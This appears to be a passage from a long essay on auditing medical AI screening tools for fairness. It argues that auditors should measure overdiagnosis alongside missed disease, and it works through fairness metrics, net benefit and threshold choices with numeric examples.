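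A study of autism diagnosis gives a good reason to report both overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis. In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, an algorithm underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups, while the existing diagnostic measures had systematically overdiagnosed children. An auditor who compared only missed cases would see the algorithm's underdiagnosis but not the existing measures' overdiagnosis.

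| Audit | Missed disease by group | False alarms by group |
|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | Main measure | Yes, as "overdiagnosis" |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Main measure | In a supplementary figure |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | Main measure | For "no finding" only |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as "overdiagnosis" |
| Moroianu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Main measure | Only as a total |
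| Lotfinia and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Askari and Golnari | Main measure | No |

None of the audits in the table measures overdiagnosis in Helen's sense. Their labels record whether a finding is present. To measure overdiagnosis, an auditor would also need to know how severe the finding was or what later happened to the patient.

This omission matters little for many hospital X-rays, because people with pneumonia or a collapsed lung usually need treatment. It matters much more if auditors apply the same measures to cancer screening.

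Many medical AI products may never have had a fairness audit. In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) say formal checks of whether medical AI works equally well for different patients are rare. They cite an analysis of 691 devices cleared by American regulators, in which 95.5% had no demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them.

### Whether a clinician will correct the mistake

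Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues put missed disease first because a patient whom the model wrongly calls healthy may get no treatment, whereas a misdiagnosed patient still sees a clinician, who can use other symptoms and data to "clarify the mistake". They were thinking mainly of triage, where a model helps decide which patients a doctor sees first. The argument is good in that setting, because a wrongly flagged patient is seen early while a missed one waits.

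The argument also applies to Ruth, because her biopsy showed that the alarm was false. She went through the biopsy and a fortnight of worry before the mistake was corrected, and a group with many more false alarms would go through more of both.

It fails for Helen, whose cancer was real but would never have harmed her. The radiologist who checks the flag sees a suspicious mass, the biopsy finds cancer, and a second pathologist would probably agree. Because the diagnosis is correct, each check finds no error and makes the doctors more confident in a diagnosis that can only hurt her.

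Clinicians reject some flags before a biopsy, as the British arbitrators did when they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. This may have spared some of those women overdiagnosis. But the arbitrators were judging whether the scan looked like cancer, and could not tell which cancers were harmless.

Missed disease is in fact the easier of the two to discover, because patients often return with symptoms.

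A better reason for prioritizing missed disease is that it can do more harm. Many people would accept several cases like Helen's to prevent one like Maria's. But to make that trade, an auditor has to estimate how many cases like Helen's there are, which isn't possible from an audit of missed disease alone.

A detector can even score better on such an audit by overdiagnosing more people. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 cancers, of which 80 are dangerous and 20 are harmless. The detector finds 72 of the dangerous cancers in each group, but 18 of the harmless ones in group A and only 10 in group B. Its false-negative rate across all cancers is 10% in group A and 18% in group B, so the auditor reports that it underdiagnoses group B. If the developer closes the gap by making the detector flag eight more harmless cancers in group B, it passes the audit, but it has overdiagnosed eight more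 people and found no more dangerous cancers.

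## Measuring both failures in each group

To measure both failures, an auditor needs to know how much dangerous disease the detector misses in each group, how many false alarms it raises, and how many people it overdiagnoses. The number of people overdiagnosed depends on how much of the group's disease is harmless. Nobody can observe that directly, so the auditor has to use a range of estimates.

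### The formulas

Five quantities determine all three figures, and each can differ between groups:

- *p* is the prevalence, the share of screened people who have the disease.
- *u* is the inconsequential share of that disease.
- *c* is the chance that the detector flags a consequential case.
- *i* is the chance that it flags an inconsequential case.
- *f* is the false-positive rate.

| Per person screened | Formula |
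|---|---|
| Missed consequential disease | *p* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *c*) |
| False positives | (1 − *p*) × *f* |
| Overdiagnosis | *p* × *u* × *i* |

In the earlier six-cell example, 1% of people had cancer, 20% of the cancers were inconsequential, and the detector flagged 90% of those. The formula gives 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0018, or 18 overdiagnosed people in 10,000. This assumes every flag leads to a diagnosis. If radiologists dismiss 30% of the flags on inconsequential cancers, the auditor should multiply the result by 0.7.

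The ordinary false-negative rate combines the two kinds of disease. It equals 1 − (1 − *u*)*c* − *ui*, so a difference in *u* alone can make it differ between two groups, even if the detector finds each kind of disease at the same rate in both.

### Equal error rates, unequal overdiagnosis

A detector satisfies equalised odds if its false-negative rate and its false-positive rate are each the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this condition and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which covers only people who have the outcome of interest. Auditors who compare only rates of missed disease, as many do for chest X-rays, are testing for equal opportunity.

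Suppose a programme screens 100,000 younger people and 100,000 older people. In the younger group, 600 people have the disease, and it is inconsequential in 60 of them. In the older group, 1,000 have it, and it is inconsequential in 400. In both groups, the detector flags 80% of consequential cases, 80% of inconsequential cases, and 3% of people without the disease.

| Per 100,000 screened | Younger group | Older group |
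|---|---|---|
| Consequential disease found | 432 | 480 |
| Consequential disease missed | 108 | 120 |
| Overdiagnosed | 48 | 320 |
| False positives | 2,982 | 2,970 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 21.2% |

The detector satisfies equalised odds exactly, yet it overdiagnoses nearly seven times as many older people as younger people. The share of flags that find consequential disease is almost the same in both groups, at 12.5% and 12.7%. The older group looks better served by positive predictive value because more of its flags end in a confirmed diagnosis, but nearly all of that difference is due to overdiagnosis.

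Hardt and colleagues call their condition "oblivious", meaning that an auditor can check it using only each person's group, label and prediction. They acknowledge that such a test can't distinguish between some situations that people would judge very differently. Overdiagnosis is one example. If only 10% of the older group's disease were inconsequential, the detector would overdiagnose 80 older people instead of 320, but every label and prediction would stay the same.

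Requiring equal overdiagnosis in the two groups would be unreasonable. To overdiagnose only 48 older people, the detector would have to flag 12% of their harmless disease while still flagging 80% of the dangerous disease, and nobody has shown that a detector can do this. But older people deciding whether to have the test, and whoever sets the age at which screening stops, should know about the difference.

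### Why the usual fairness conditions conflict

Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value in every group. Chouldechova studied it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) because of a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups.

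Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that one led to the other. In any group, the false-positive rate (FPR), false-negative rate (FNR), positive predictive value (PPV) and prevalence *p* obey this equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different prevalence, their false-positive rates, their false-negative rates or both must differ. In the screening example, a developer could achieve predictive parity by raising the older group's false-positive rate from 3% to 5% while still finding 80% of the disease. This would lower the older group's PPV to the younger group's 13.9%, but it would add 2,000 false alarms and benefit nobody.

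Calibration concerns the detector's scores before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 30% of the people who score 30% have the disease. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because one group may have more people scoring far above it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration conflicts with a version of equalised odds for scores. That version requires healthy people to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and sick people to have the same average score, *y*. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of sick people in each group. In the screening example, that gives two equations:

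- Younger group: 99,400*x* + 600*y* = 600
- Older group: 99,000*x* + 1,000*y* = 1,000

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, a detector that is never wrong. If the groups had the same prevalence, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a detector can't come close to meeting all the conditions unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' prevalences are nearly equal.

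This conflict also appears in medical imaging. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared their chest X-ray models, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

Choosing between these conditions would not settle the question of overdiagnosis, because all of them treat disease as a single outcome. Suppose a score of 50% means a 50% chance of cancer in both younger and older people, and the cancers at that score have the same mix of consequential and inconsequential disease as each group's cancers overall. Although the score is perfectly calibrated for cancer, a younger person with that score has a 45% chance of consequential cancer, and an older person has a 30% chance.

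It is better to count harmless disease separately than to count only consequential disease as disease. The second approach would bring the groups' prevalences close together (0.54% and 0.60%) and remove most of the conflict, but overdiagnosed people would then count as false positives. The older group's 320 would be hard to notice among 2,970 ordinary false alarms, and the groups' false-positive rates would be 3.0% and 3.3%.

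### When a gap in missed disease is misleading

Now suppose a different detector finds 80% of consequential disease in both groups, but only 50% of inconsequential disease.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential disease found | 432 of 540 | 480 of 600 |
| Inconsequential disease found | 30 of 60 | 200 of 400 |
| False-negative rate, all disease | 23% | 32% |
| False-negative rate, consequential disease | 20% | 20% |

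This detector is better because it finds the same dangerous disease and overdiagnoses fewer people in both groups. But an auditor who compares false-negative rates would report that it underdiagnoses older people by 9 percentage points.

To close that gap, the developer could lower the older group's threshold until the detector finds 90 more cases. The detector had missed 320 cases in that group, 200 of them inconsequential. If the lower threshold picks up both kinds in proportion, about 56 of the 90 will be overdiagnoses and 34 will be dangerous. Before the change, the detector overdiagnosed about 0.4 older people for each dangerous case it found. Among the 90 extra cases, that ratio is about 1.7. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

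The 34 dangerous cases might still justify the change. An auditor could weigh them against the harm using net benefit, a score that credits useful detections and subtracts harmful ones. But the change would not make the detector fairer. Closing the false gap would create a real difference between the groups, with the detector missing 14% of dangerous disease in the older group and 20% in the younger group.

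*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains when such gaps arise. If disease looks the same in both groups and the detector has no information about group membership, error rates will match even if one group has more disease. If disease looks different between them, even the best possible detector can have unequal error rates. Here the disease differs because the older group has more of the harmless kind, which this detector finds less often.

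They suggest reweighting the data to make the groups comparable. In this example, the auditor would reweight the older group's cases to match the younger group's mix of 90% consequential and 10% inconsequential. The older group's false-negative rate would then be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%, the same as the younger group's. A real auditor would have to reweight by a recorded variable, such as tumour grade, so some of the false gap would probably remain.

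Another solution is to change the definition of fairness. In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), a decision is fair if, among people it would affect in the same way, each group is equally likely to receive it. In the paper's example, a judge decides whom to detain before trial. In both groups, the judge detains 80% of the people who would reoffend whether or not they were detained, 50% of those who would reoffend only if released, and 20% of those who would never reoffend. Yet among the people who did reoffend, the judge had detained 60% in one group and 50% in the other, because the groups contained different mixes of people.

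Some screened patients, like Maria, would die without treatment and survive with it. Others, like Helen, have a cancer that would not harm them either way, and others would die of their cancer whatever doctors did. Imai and Jiang's criterion would require the detector to flag each of these types equally often in every group. Dividing disease into consequential and inconsequential is simpler, because it considers only what would happen without a diagnosis. The detector in the table is fair by that simpler standard.

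This is a better standard than equalised odds for judging whether a detector treats similar patients alike. But it doesn't limit overdiagnosis, which is still 30 in one group and 200 in the other. It also depends on types that nobody can observe. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how to use a randomised experiment to estimate the gap between groups within each type, and compare that gap with and without the algorithm. A trial like MASAI could in principle support a similar comparison, but only after long follow-up.

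### Working with an unknown inconsequential share

Published estimates usually give the share of screen-detected cancers that are overdiagnosed, whereas *u* also covers the disease that the detector missed. In the last example, *u* is 40% in the older group, but only 200 of the 680 cases found, or 29%, are overdiagnosed. An auditor with a published estimate should therefore multiply it by the number of cancers found instead of using it as *u* in the formula.

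The auditor should also use different ranges for different groups when there is evidence that they differ. Ryser and colleagues' model, for example, put overdiagnosis at 11.5% of cancers found at a first mammogram at age 50 and 23.6% of those found at a last mammogram at 74. Suppose the auditor tries 5%, 10% and 20% for the younger group and 10%, 20% and 40% for the older group. The detector found 462 cancers in the younger group and 680 in the older. This table shows how many more older people than younger people it overdiagnosed per 100,000 screened:

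| | Younger share 5% | Younger share 10% | Younger share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older share 10%** | 45 more | 22 more | 24 fewer |
| **Older share 20%** | 113 more | 90 more | 44 more |
| **Older share 40%** | 249 more | 226 more | 180 more |

The older group has fewer overdiagnoses only if its share is less than about two-thirds of the younger group's (462 / 680 = 68%). That seems very unlikely, because older people are more likely to die of something else first. So the auditor can be fairly confident that the older group has more overdiagnosis, but not about how much more.

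Missed consequential disease is harder to estimate, because the auditor also needs to know which cancers the detector missed. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) gives bounds for a similar problem in criminal justice, where the labels recorded arrests and so left out people who had reoffended without being caught. Cancer labels have the opposite fault, because they include harmless cases the auditor wants to exclude, but the same reasoning works with the labels reversed.

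Suppose the auditor somehow knows that 60 of the younger group's 600 cancers and 400 of the older group's 1,000 are inconsequential, but not which ones. In the older group the detector missed 320 cancers. If all 320 were harmless, the other 80 harmless cancers are among those it found. If none were, all 400 are. The same reasoning gives the other bounds:

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
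| Overdiagnosed | 0 to 60 | 80 to 400 |
| Consequential disease missed | 14% to 26% | 0% to 53% |

The detector must have overdiagnosed more older people than younger people. But these data can't show in which group it missed a larger share of dangerous disease, even though the ordinary false-negative rates of 23% and 32% seem to.

Without a good estimate of the inconsequential share, the bounds can become too wide to use. If only 20% of the older group's cancers were inconsequential, all 200 could be among the 320 missed, and the lower bound on overdiagnosis would be zero. Assuming that the detector flags inconsequential cancers at least half as often as dangerous ones raises the lower bound to about 76. The auditor should state any such assumption next to the result, so that readers can reject it.

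A simpler test is to change some labels and see whether the result changes. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) does this by flipping the labels of part of the test set and measuring the gap between groups again. An auditor of overdiagnosis could relabel some of the cancers as harmless. But choosing them at random would be a mistake, because that assumes the detector finds harmless and dangerous cancers equally often. In the example, random relabelling would leave the false-negative rates at about 23% and 32%, so the auditor could mistake the false gap for a real one. The auditor should also try relabelling mostly the missed cancers, then mostly the found ones.

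Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, tested how three common faults in data affect fairness measures, and an audit of cancer screening can have all of them:

- The label stands in for what the auditor really wants to know, as when a biopsy result stands in for dangerous disease.
- The data cover only some people, as when only flagged patients have biopsies.
- Someone's actions change the outcome, as treatment does.

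All 14 standard datasets examined had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three. Realistic amounts of error often made the bounds too wide to be informative. Predictive parity was the most fragile measure, and the most robust was a comparison of how many people the system flags in each group, which doesn't depend on outcome labels. Auditors should report that comparison too, although it can't separate useful flags from harmful ones.

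### Four indirect measures

An auditor can narrow the range with four other measurements, each calculated separately for every group. All of them can mislead.

**Low-grade share.** If a larger share of one group's screen-detected cancers is low-grade, that group probably has more overdiagnosis. But grade doesn't account for age, and the share can fall even if overdiagnosis doesn't. Suppose a detector finds 400 cancers, 100 of them low-grade, and an update lets it find 100 more high-grade cancers. The low-grade share drops from 25% to 20%, but the detector overdiagnoses as many people as before. The auditor should report the number of low-grade cancers per 100,000 people screened as well as the share.

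Differences in disease severity can also distort comparisons of sensitivity between groups. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that people with poor access to care often arrive with more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Suppose a detector finds 95% of advanced cancers in everyone, but 70% of early cancers in a well-served group and 60% in a poorly served one. If 20% of the first group's cancers are advanced and 60% of the second group's are, overall sensitivity is 75% in the first group and 81% in the second. The detector appears to work better for the poorly served group, although it is worse at finding that group's early cancers. Breaking sensitivity down by stage would reveal this.

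**Interval cancers** help measure how much dangerous disease screening missed, but not how much it overdiagnosed, since a detector can find many more harmless cancers without changing the number of interval cancers. A group with faster-growing disease will have more interval cancers even if the detector works equally well for that group, because some cancers start after the scan. Access to care also affects the count. People who pay for extra scans between screening rounds may have interval cancers that never caused symptoms, and some of those are themselves overdiagnosed. People who rarely see a doctor may have their cancers diagnosed too late to count as interval cancers.

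If early diagnoses rise sharply in a group but the incidence of advanced disease doesn't fall, there has probably been a lot of overdiagnosis, unless the group's underlying risk has changed. Suppose 50 people per 100,000 used to develop advanced cancer each year, and rising risk would have increased that to 60, but screening prevented 10 of those cases. The rate would still be 50, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that screening had achieved nothing.

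**Long-run excess incidence** comes closest to measuring overdiagnosis itself, but the auditor needs similar unscreened people from the same group, who may not exist. It also takes so long that the detector may no longer be in use when the result is ready. Stopping follow-up early overstates overdiagnosis and can hide differences between age groups, as it did in the simulation by Poelhekken and colleagues.

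The measures are more convincing together. If an older group has many more low-grade cancers than before, but about as many interval cancers and no fewer advanced ones, overdiagnosis is a likely explanation. If interval and advanced cancers both fall, the detector is probably finding at least some dangerous disease earlier.

### Small groups and overlapping identities

Screening programmes can have many participants and still have too few cancers to compare groups. Missed disease can occur only in people who have the disease, so the number of cancers in the smallest group determines what an audit can detect. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, give a formula for the smallest gap that an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting:

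Smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

Here *q* is a typical error rate and *n* is the number of people with the disease in the smallest group. To detect the gap between 23% and 32%, an auditor would need nearly 400 cancers in each group. At 600 cancers per 100,000 people, the auditor would have to screen about 65,000 people in the younger group alone.

Roy and colleagues tested their audit on artificial data for 16 diseases. Gaps between racial groups were larger than gaps between people with and without secure access to food. Yet the racial gaps were statistically significant for only 11 diseases, while the food-security gaps were significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine people with the disease on average, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. Age gaps averaged 11 percentage points but were never significant, because the audit could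 reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Reporting "no significant difference by age" would therefore have given false reassurance.

Confidence intervals show how uncertain error rates are in small groups. If a detector misses 10 of a group's 40 cancers, the false-negative rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 40%. If it misses none of 12, the interval still runs from zero to about 26%. These intervals account only for chance, so for overdiagnosis the auditor should also show results under the low, middle and high assumptions about the inconsequential share, because uncertainty about that share will often matter more than chance.

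Some measures are biased against small groups. Ferrante and Echeveste warn that a common measure of calibration error rises as the sample shrinks. It sorts people into bins by score, then averages the absolute differences between predicted and actual disease rates, so random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose people who score 20% have a 20% chance of disease. The measured error will average about 10 percentage points in a sample of 10 such people, and about one point in a sample of 1,000. The auditor can compare equal-sized samples, though this discards data from the larger group.

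Groups also overlap. An auditor who divides people by two sexes, five age bands, five racial groups and three types of insurance gets 150 combinations. If the programme finds 600 cancers, each combination has an average of four. Testing every combination at the usual 5% level would produce seven or eight statistically significant gaps by chance, even if the detector worked equally well for everyone.

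It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on who is most likely to be harmed. For overdiagnosis, these might include older people who have serious heart disease, or who have generous insurance and frequent scans. The auditor can pool several years or hospitals to get more cases, and should correct for the number of comparisons. If a combination still has too few cases to judge, the auditor should say so and report the counts. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer members. They did not find that the smallest combinations consistently had the most missed disease, so auditors can't assume that a group too small to measure is the worst off.

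The auditor should also check which patients' records lack demographic data. For the Boston X-rays, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, which left about 100,000 images without either. Any comparison by race or insurance in those data therefore describes unusually ill patients.

### A specimen results table

The table below shows how an auditor might report on the detector that finds 80% of consequential disease and 50% of inconsequential disease. The counts by grade and stage are invented, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The auditor doesn't know which cancers were consequential, so the auditor uses high-grade cancers as a proxy.

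The false-negative rate for all cancers differs by 9 points, but the rate for high-grade cancers is the same in both groups. The 9-point gap therefore doesn't justify recommending a lower threshold for older people. The true false-negative rates for high-grade cancers could still differ by up to about 6 points in either direction. Older people probably have more overdiagnosis, since the two groups' shares would be equal only if the younger group's were near the top of its range and the older group's near the bottom.

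| Per 100,000 people screened | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Known cancers | 600 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 2,982 (3.0% of people without cancer) | 2,970 (3.0% of people without cancer) |
| Positive predictive value | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| All cancers missed | 138 of 600, or 23% (20% to 27%) | 320 of 1,000, or 32% (29% to 35%) |
| High-grade cancers missed | 60 of 300, or 20% (16% to 25%) | 68 of 340, or 20% (16% to 25%) |
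| Assumed overdiagnosed share of cancers found: low, middle, high | 5%, 10%, 20% | 10%, 20%, 40% |
| People overdiagnosed: low, middle, high | 23, 46, 92 | 68, 136, 272 |
| Low-grade cancers found | 92 of 462 (20%) | 238 of 680 (35%) |
| Interval cancers | 70 (55 to 88) | 76 (60 to 95) |
| Advanced cancers per year, before and after the detector | 95 and 88 | 110 and 107 |
| Long-run excess incidence | Too early to measure | Too early to measure |

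## Setting thresholds and changing care when the two errors conflict

Suppose an audit finds that a detector misses dangerous cancers more often in younger people and overdiagnoses older people more often. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed cancers but increase overdiagnosis, and raising it would do the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much overdiagnosis is worth accepting to find one additional dangerous cancer.

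### Adding overdiagnosis to net benefit

Flagging a person who has the disease brings some benefit, and flagging a person who doesn't have it does some harm. If the chance of disease is *t*, the two balance when harm / benefit = *t* / (1 − *t*), and that value of *t* is the best threshold. A programme that would accept 50 false alarms to find one cancer should flag anyone whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Net benefit uses the same ratio to weigh false positives against true positives:

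Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / people screened

This gives full credit for every true positive, including Helen. An auditor can correct that by splitting the true positives and adding a penalty:

Adjusted net benefit = (consequential cases found − *w* × false positives − *v* × people overdiagnosed) / people screened

Here *w* is *t* / (1 − *t*), and *v* is the harm of one overdiagnosis compared with the benefit of finding one consequential case. If *v* is 0.5, two overdiagnoses cancel out the benefit of finding one dangerous cancer. The ordinary formula in effect sets *v* at −1, as if overdiagnosis were a benefit.

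In this invented example, the detector has a strict setting, which the programme uses now, and a lenient one. All figures are per 100,000 people screened, and *w* is 1/50.

| | Younger, strict | Younger, lenient | Older, strict | Older, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cancers found | 351 of 540 | 432 of 540 | 420 of 600 | 480 of 600 |
| People overdiagnosed | 18 | 36 | 140 | 240 |
| False positives | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
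| Ordinary net benefit | 339 | 408 | 530 | 660 |
| Adjusted, *v* = 0.1 | 319 | 368 | 376 | 396 |
| Adjusted, *v* = 0.5 | 312 | 354 | 320 | 300 |

The lenient setting has the higher ordinary net benefit for everyone. With the penalty, it is still better for younger people unless *v* is above about 2.8, but for older people it is better only when *v* is below 0.3.

The auditor also has to allow for uncertainty about which cancers are harmless. The lenient setting finds 160 more cancers in older people, and the table assumes that 100 of them are overdiagnosed. If only 50 were overdiagnosed, the lenient setting would be better for any *v* below 1.6. If 130 were, the strict setting would be better however small *v* was. An auditor who reports a preferred threshold should therefore show it for several values of both *v* and the overdiagnosed share.

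### Who should set the weight

The weight is a judgement about what people value, so the body responsible for the programme should set it with patients and members of the public, rather than leaving it to the developer or the auditor alone. That body should publish the weight before anyone sees which threshold it leads to. Liu, Ding and colleagues say in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) that the trade-off in a decision tool should match the institution's policy, even where that policy is only implicit.

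A panel may say how many overdiagnoses it would accept to prevent one death, but *v* depends on how many it would accept to find one dangerous cancer early. Suppose the panel would accept ten overdiagnoses to prevent one death, and finding a dangerous cancer early prevents a death one time in five. Preventing one death then means finding five dangerous cancers, so the panel accepts two overdiagnoses for each, and *v* is 0.5. A programme that used the panel's answer directly would set *v* at 0.1 and mistakenly choose the lenient setting for older people.

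Patients will disagree with any single weight. Auditors can allow for this by averaging net benefit over the thresholds that different people would choose, but *The continuous net benefit* (2024) identifies a flaw in the usual average, which assumes that everyone gains equally from a true positive and that people differ only in how much they mind a false alarm. If one woman's threshold is 1% and another's is 10%, the formula treats the second as minding false alarms 11 times as much. Her threshold may instead be higher because she expects less from early treatment, as many people with other serious illnesses reasonably would.

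A detector usually applies one threshold to thousands of people, so most of the choices a person can make come before and after the scan. People can decline screening, choose a repeat scan over an immediate biopsy if that is safe, or choose monitoring over surgery. To make these choices, they need to be told about overdiagnosis, and many clinicians don't mention it.

A hospital that uses a language model might try to state in the model's instructions how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested this with four models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, using the records of 768 women, some of whom had diabetes. They tried 11 ratios from 1:20 to 20:1 and three wordings. As the ratio changed, the answers shifted in the right direction and order in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should run the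 same test before relying on one.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold is simple, easy to explain and requires no information about the patient, but it ignores real differences in how likely a flagged cancer is to be harmless. Suppose 10% of younger people's cancers and 40% of older people's are harmless at every score, and *v* is 0.5. Finding a cancer is then worth 0.85 on average in the younger group (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5) and 0.4 in the older group (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5). The best threshold is *w* divided by the sum of *w* and that value, which gives 2.3% for younger people and 4.8% for older people.

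In the table, the best choice at *v* = 0.5 is the lenient setting for younger people and the strict one for older people, with a combined score of 674. The lenient setting for everyone scores 654, so separate thresholds add the equivalent of finding 20 more dangerous cancers among 200,000 people. That gain is worthwhile, but an error in the estimated overdiagnosed share could easily erase it.

Roy and colleagues found that group thresholds narrowed gaps in error rates in all 48 runs on artificial data, while recalibrating each group's scores separately did so in only 19. But the 150 combinations of sex, age, race and insurance in the earlier example would need 150 thresholds, each based on about four cancers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise the same objection and add that the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

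Age is the easiest characteristic to defend as a basis for thresholds, because it is on every record and directly affects the chance of dying of something else first. Race is much harder to defend. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that racial categories have unclear boundaries and that people may describe their race differently at different times. A threshold based on race would also not fix the cause of a gap between groups, which might be poor labels or an older scanner. Medicine has already had to undo one adjustment for race. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended removing race from the standard estimate of kidney function, because including it made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result.

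The law in some places also treats age and race differently. In Britain, a service provider can defend treating people differently by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but there is no such general defence for direct race discrimination. American federal rules issued in 2024 require health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A programme considering any group threshold needs legal advice for its own country. Recording race for an audit is a separate matter from setting thresholds by race, and auditors need that record to check whether the detector treats racial groups differently.

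### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Suppose a detector finds 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, with a 5% false-positive rate in both, and nobody can improve it for group B. The only way to equalise both error rates without raising false alarms is to make the detector worse for group A. The developer could ignore its output for 12% of people in group A and flag 5% of those people at random. Sensitivity in group A would then fall to 80%, while its false-positive rate would stay at 5%. For every 1,000 people with cancer in group A, 100 more would go undiagnosed, with no benefit to anyone in group B.

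Philosophers call this levelling down. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethically desirable. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* that some methods for closing gaps lower accuracy for every group.

To detect it, an auditor needs a score that can be compared between groups. Ordinary net benefit is zero in every group when nobody has screening, even if one group has far more disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that starts from how much disease each group has:

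Subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

λ is a measure of how well treatment works, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). A group scores 1 if the disease is no burden to it, and 0 if everyone has the disease and nobody gets treatment.

They tested it on a model that chose people for lung cancer scans, using records of 480,488 people in UK Biobank, a health study. They set λ at 0.2, their estimate of the reduction in lung cancer deaths. With the model, the most deprived fifth scored 9,938 per 10,000, up from 9,933 with no screening, and the least deprived fifth scored 9,976, up from 9,975. The gap narrowed because the worst-off group gained most. Scanning a random 5% of people also narrowed the gaps slightly but left every group worse off than no screening, and an auditor who compared only the gaps would have missed that harm.

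When only 3% of people could have scans, giving more of the scans to the most deprived fifth raised that group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the whole population's score by at most 0.8 per 10,000. That seems a good trade-off, and unlike random scanning, it helps the intended people.

The score counts harmless disease as a burden, so an auditor needs to correct it before using it here. In the example, the older group would start at 0.990, but at 0.994 if only consequential disease counted. The auditor should use 0.994 and the adjusted net benefit.

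Levelling down can happen with overdiagnosis too. Moving only younger people to the lenient setting would narrow the gap in overdiagnosis from 122 to 104 per 100,000, but only because 18 more younger people would be overdiagnosed. The reason to make that change is that it would find 81 more dangerous cancers.

### Changing the detector, the invitations or the follow-up

No threshold can separate Maria from Helen if the detector gives them the same score. Retraining the detector on severity labels might separate them, at least partly, by teaching it to give low-grade disease lower scores. This could reduce overdiagnosis without increasing the number of dangerous cancers missed, which changing the threshold cannot do. Outcome labels would be better in principle, but treatment distorts them and they take years to collect. Retraining also produces a new detector, so the audit has to start again.

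Xu and colleagues instead trained one shared model to adjust to each patient's age, sex and other characteristics. On a collection of skin images, the share of disease it detected was 4.1% higher than with the best competing method, and the gains were larger for underrepresented groups. Their approach avoids levelling down and doesn't require a separate model for each group. But they trained and tested the model on ordinary diagnoses, so a better score could partly reflect more overdiagnosis.

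The auditor should find out why the gap exists before choosing a remedy. Automated tools for finding the cause can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues' tool identified the cause in all 144 simulated cases where its assumptions held. But when they gave it the wrong variables to examine, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and its output showed no sign of a problem.

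An upper age limit on screening addresses competing mortality more directly than any change to the software, and a programme can adopt one without waiting for better data. But age is a crude guide to life expectancy. A fit 76-year-old may have 15 years to live, and a 62-year-old with heart failure may have three. Limits based on life expectancy fit individuals better, but the method used to estimate it can reintroduce inequality. If the estimate uses income or neighbourhood, poorer people will lose access to screening earlier because they die younger on average. An estimate based on the person's own illnesses is easier to justify, although poorer people also have more illnesses. The programme should check who is excluded and let people discuss an exception with a doctor.

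The last option is to record small findings without acting on them. South Korea's experience suggests this can work, since thyroid cancer diagnoses began to fall when doctors biopsied fewer nodules, even though scanning was still common. Software could store a faint or tiny mark and display it only if it has grown by the next scan. But some small tumours are aggressive and would grow dangerously in the meantime, so the rule has to suit the disease, and it is easier to defend for thyroid nodules than for breast masses. Patients who read about a finding in their report may also worry or pay for a biopsy elsewhere, and a doctor who leaves one alone may fear a lawsuit. A written guideline that sets the size limit and the date of the next scan gives both some protection.

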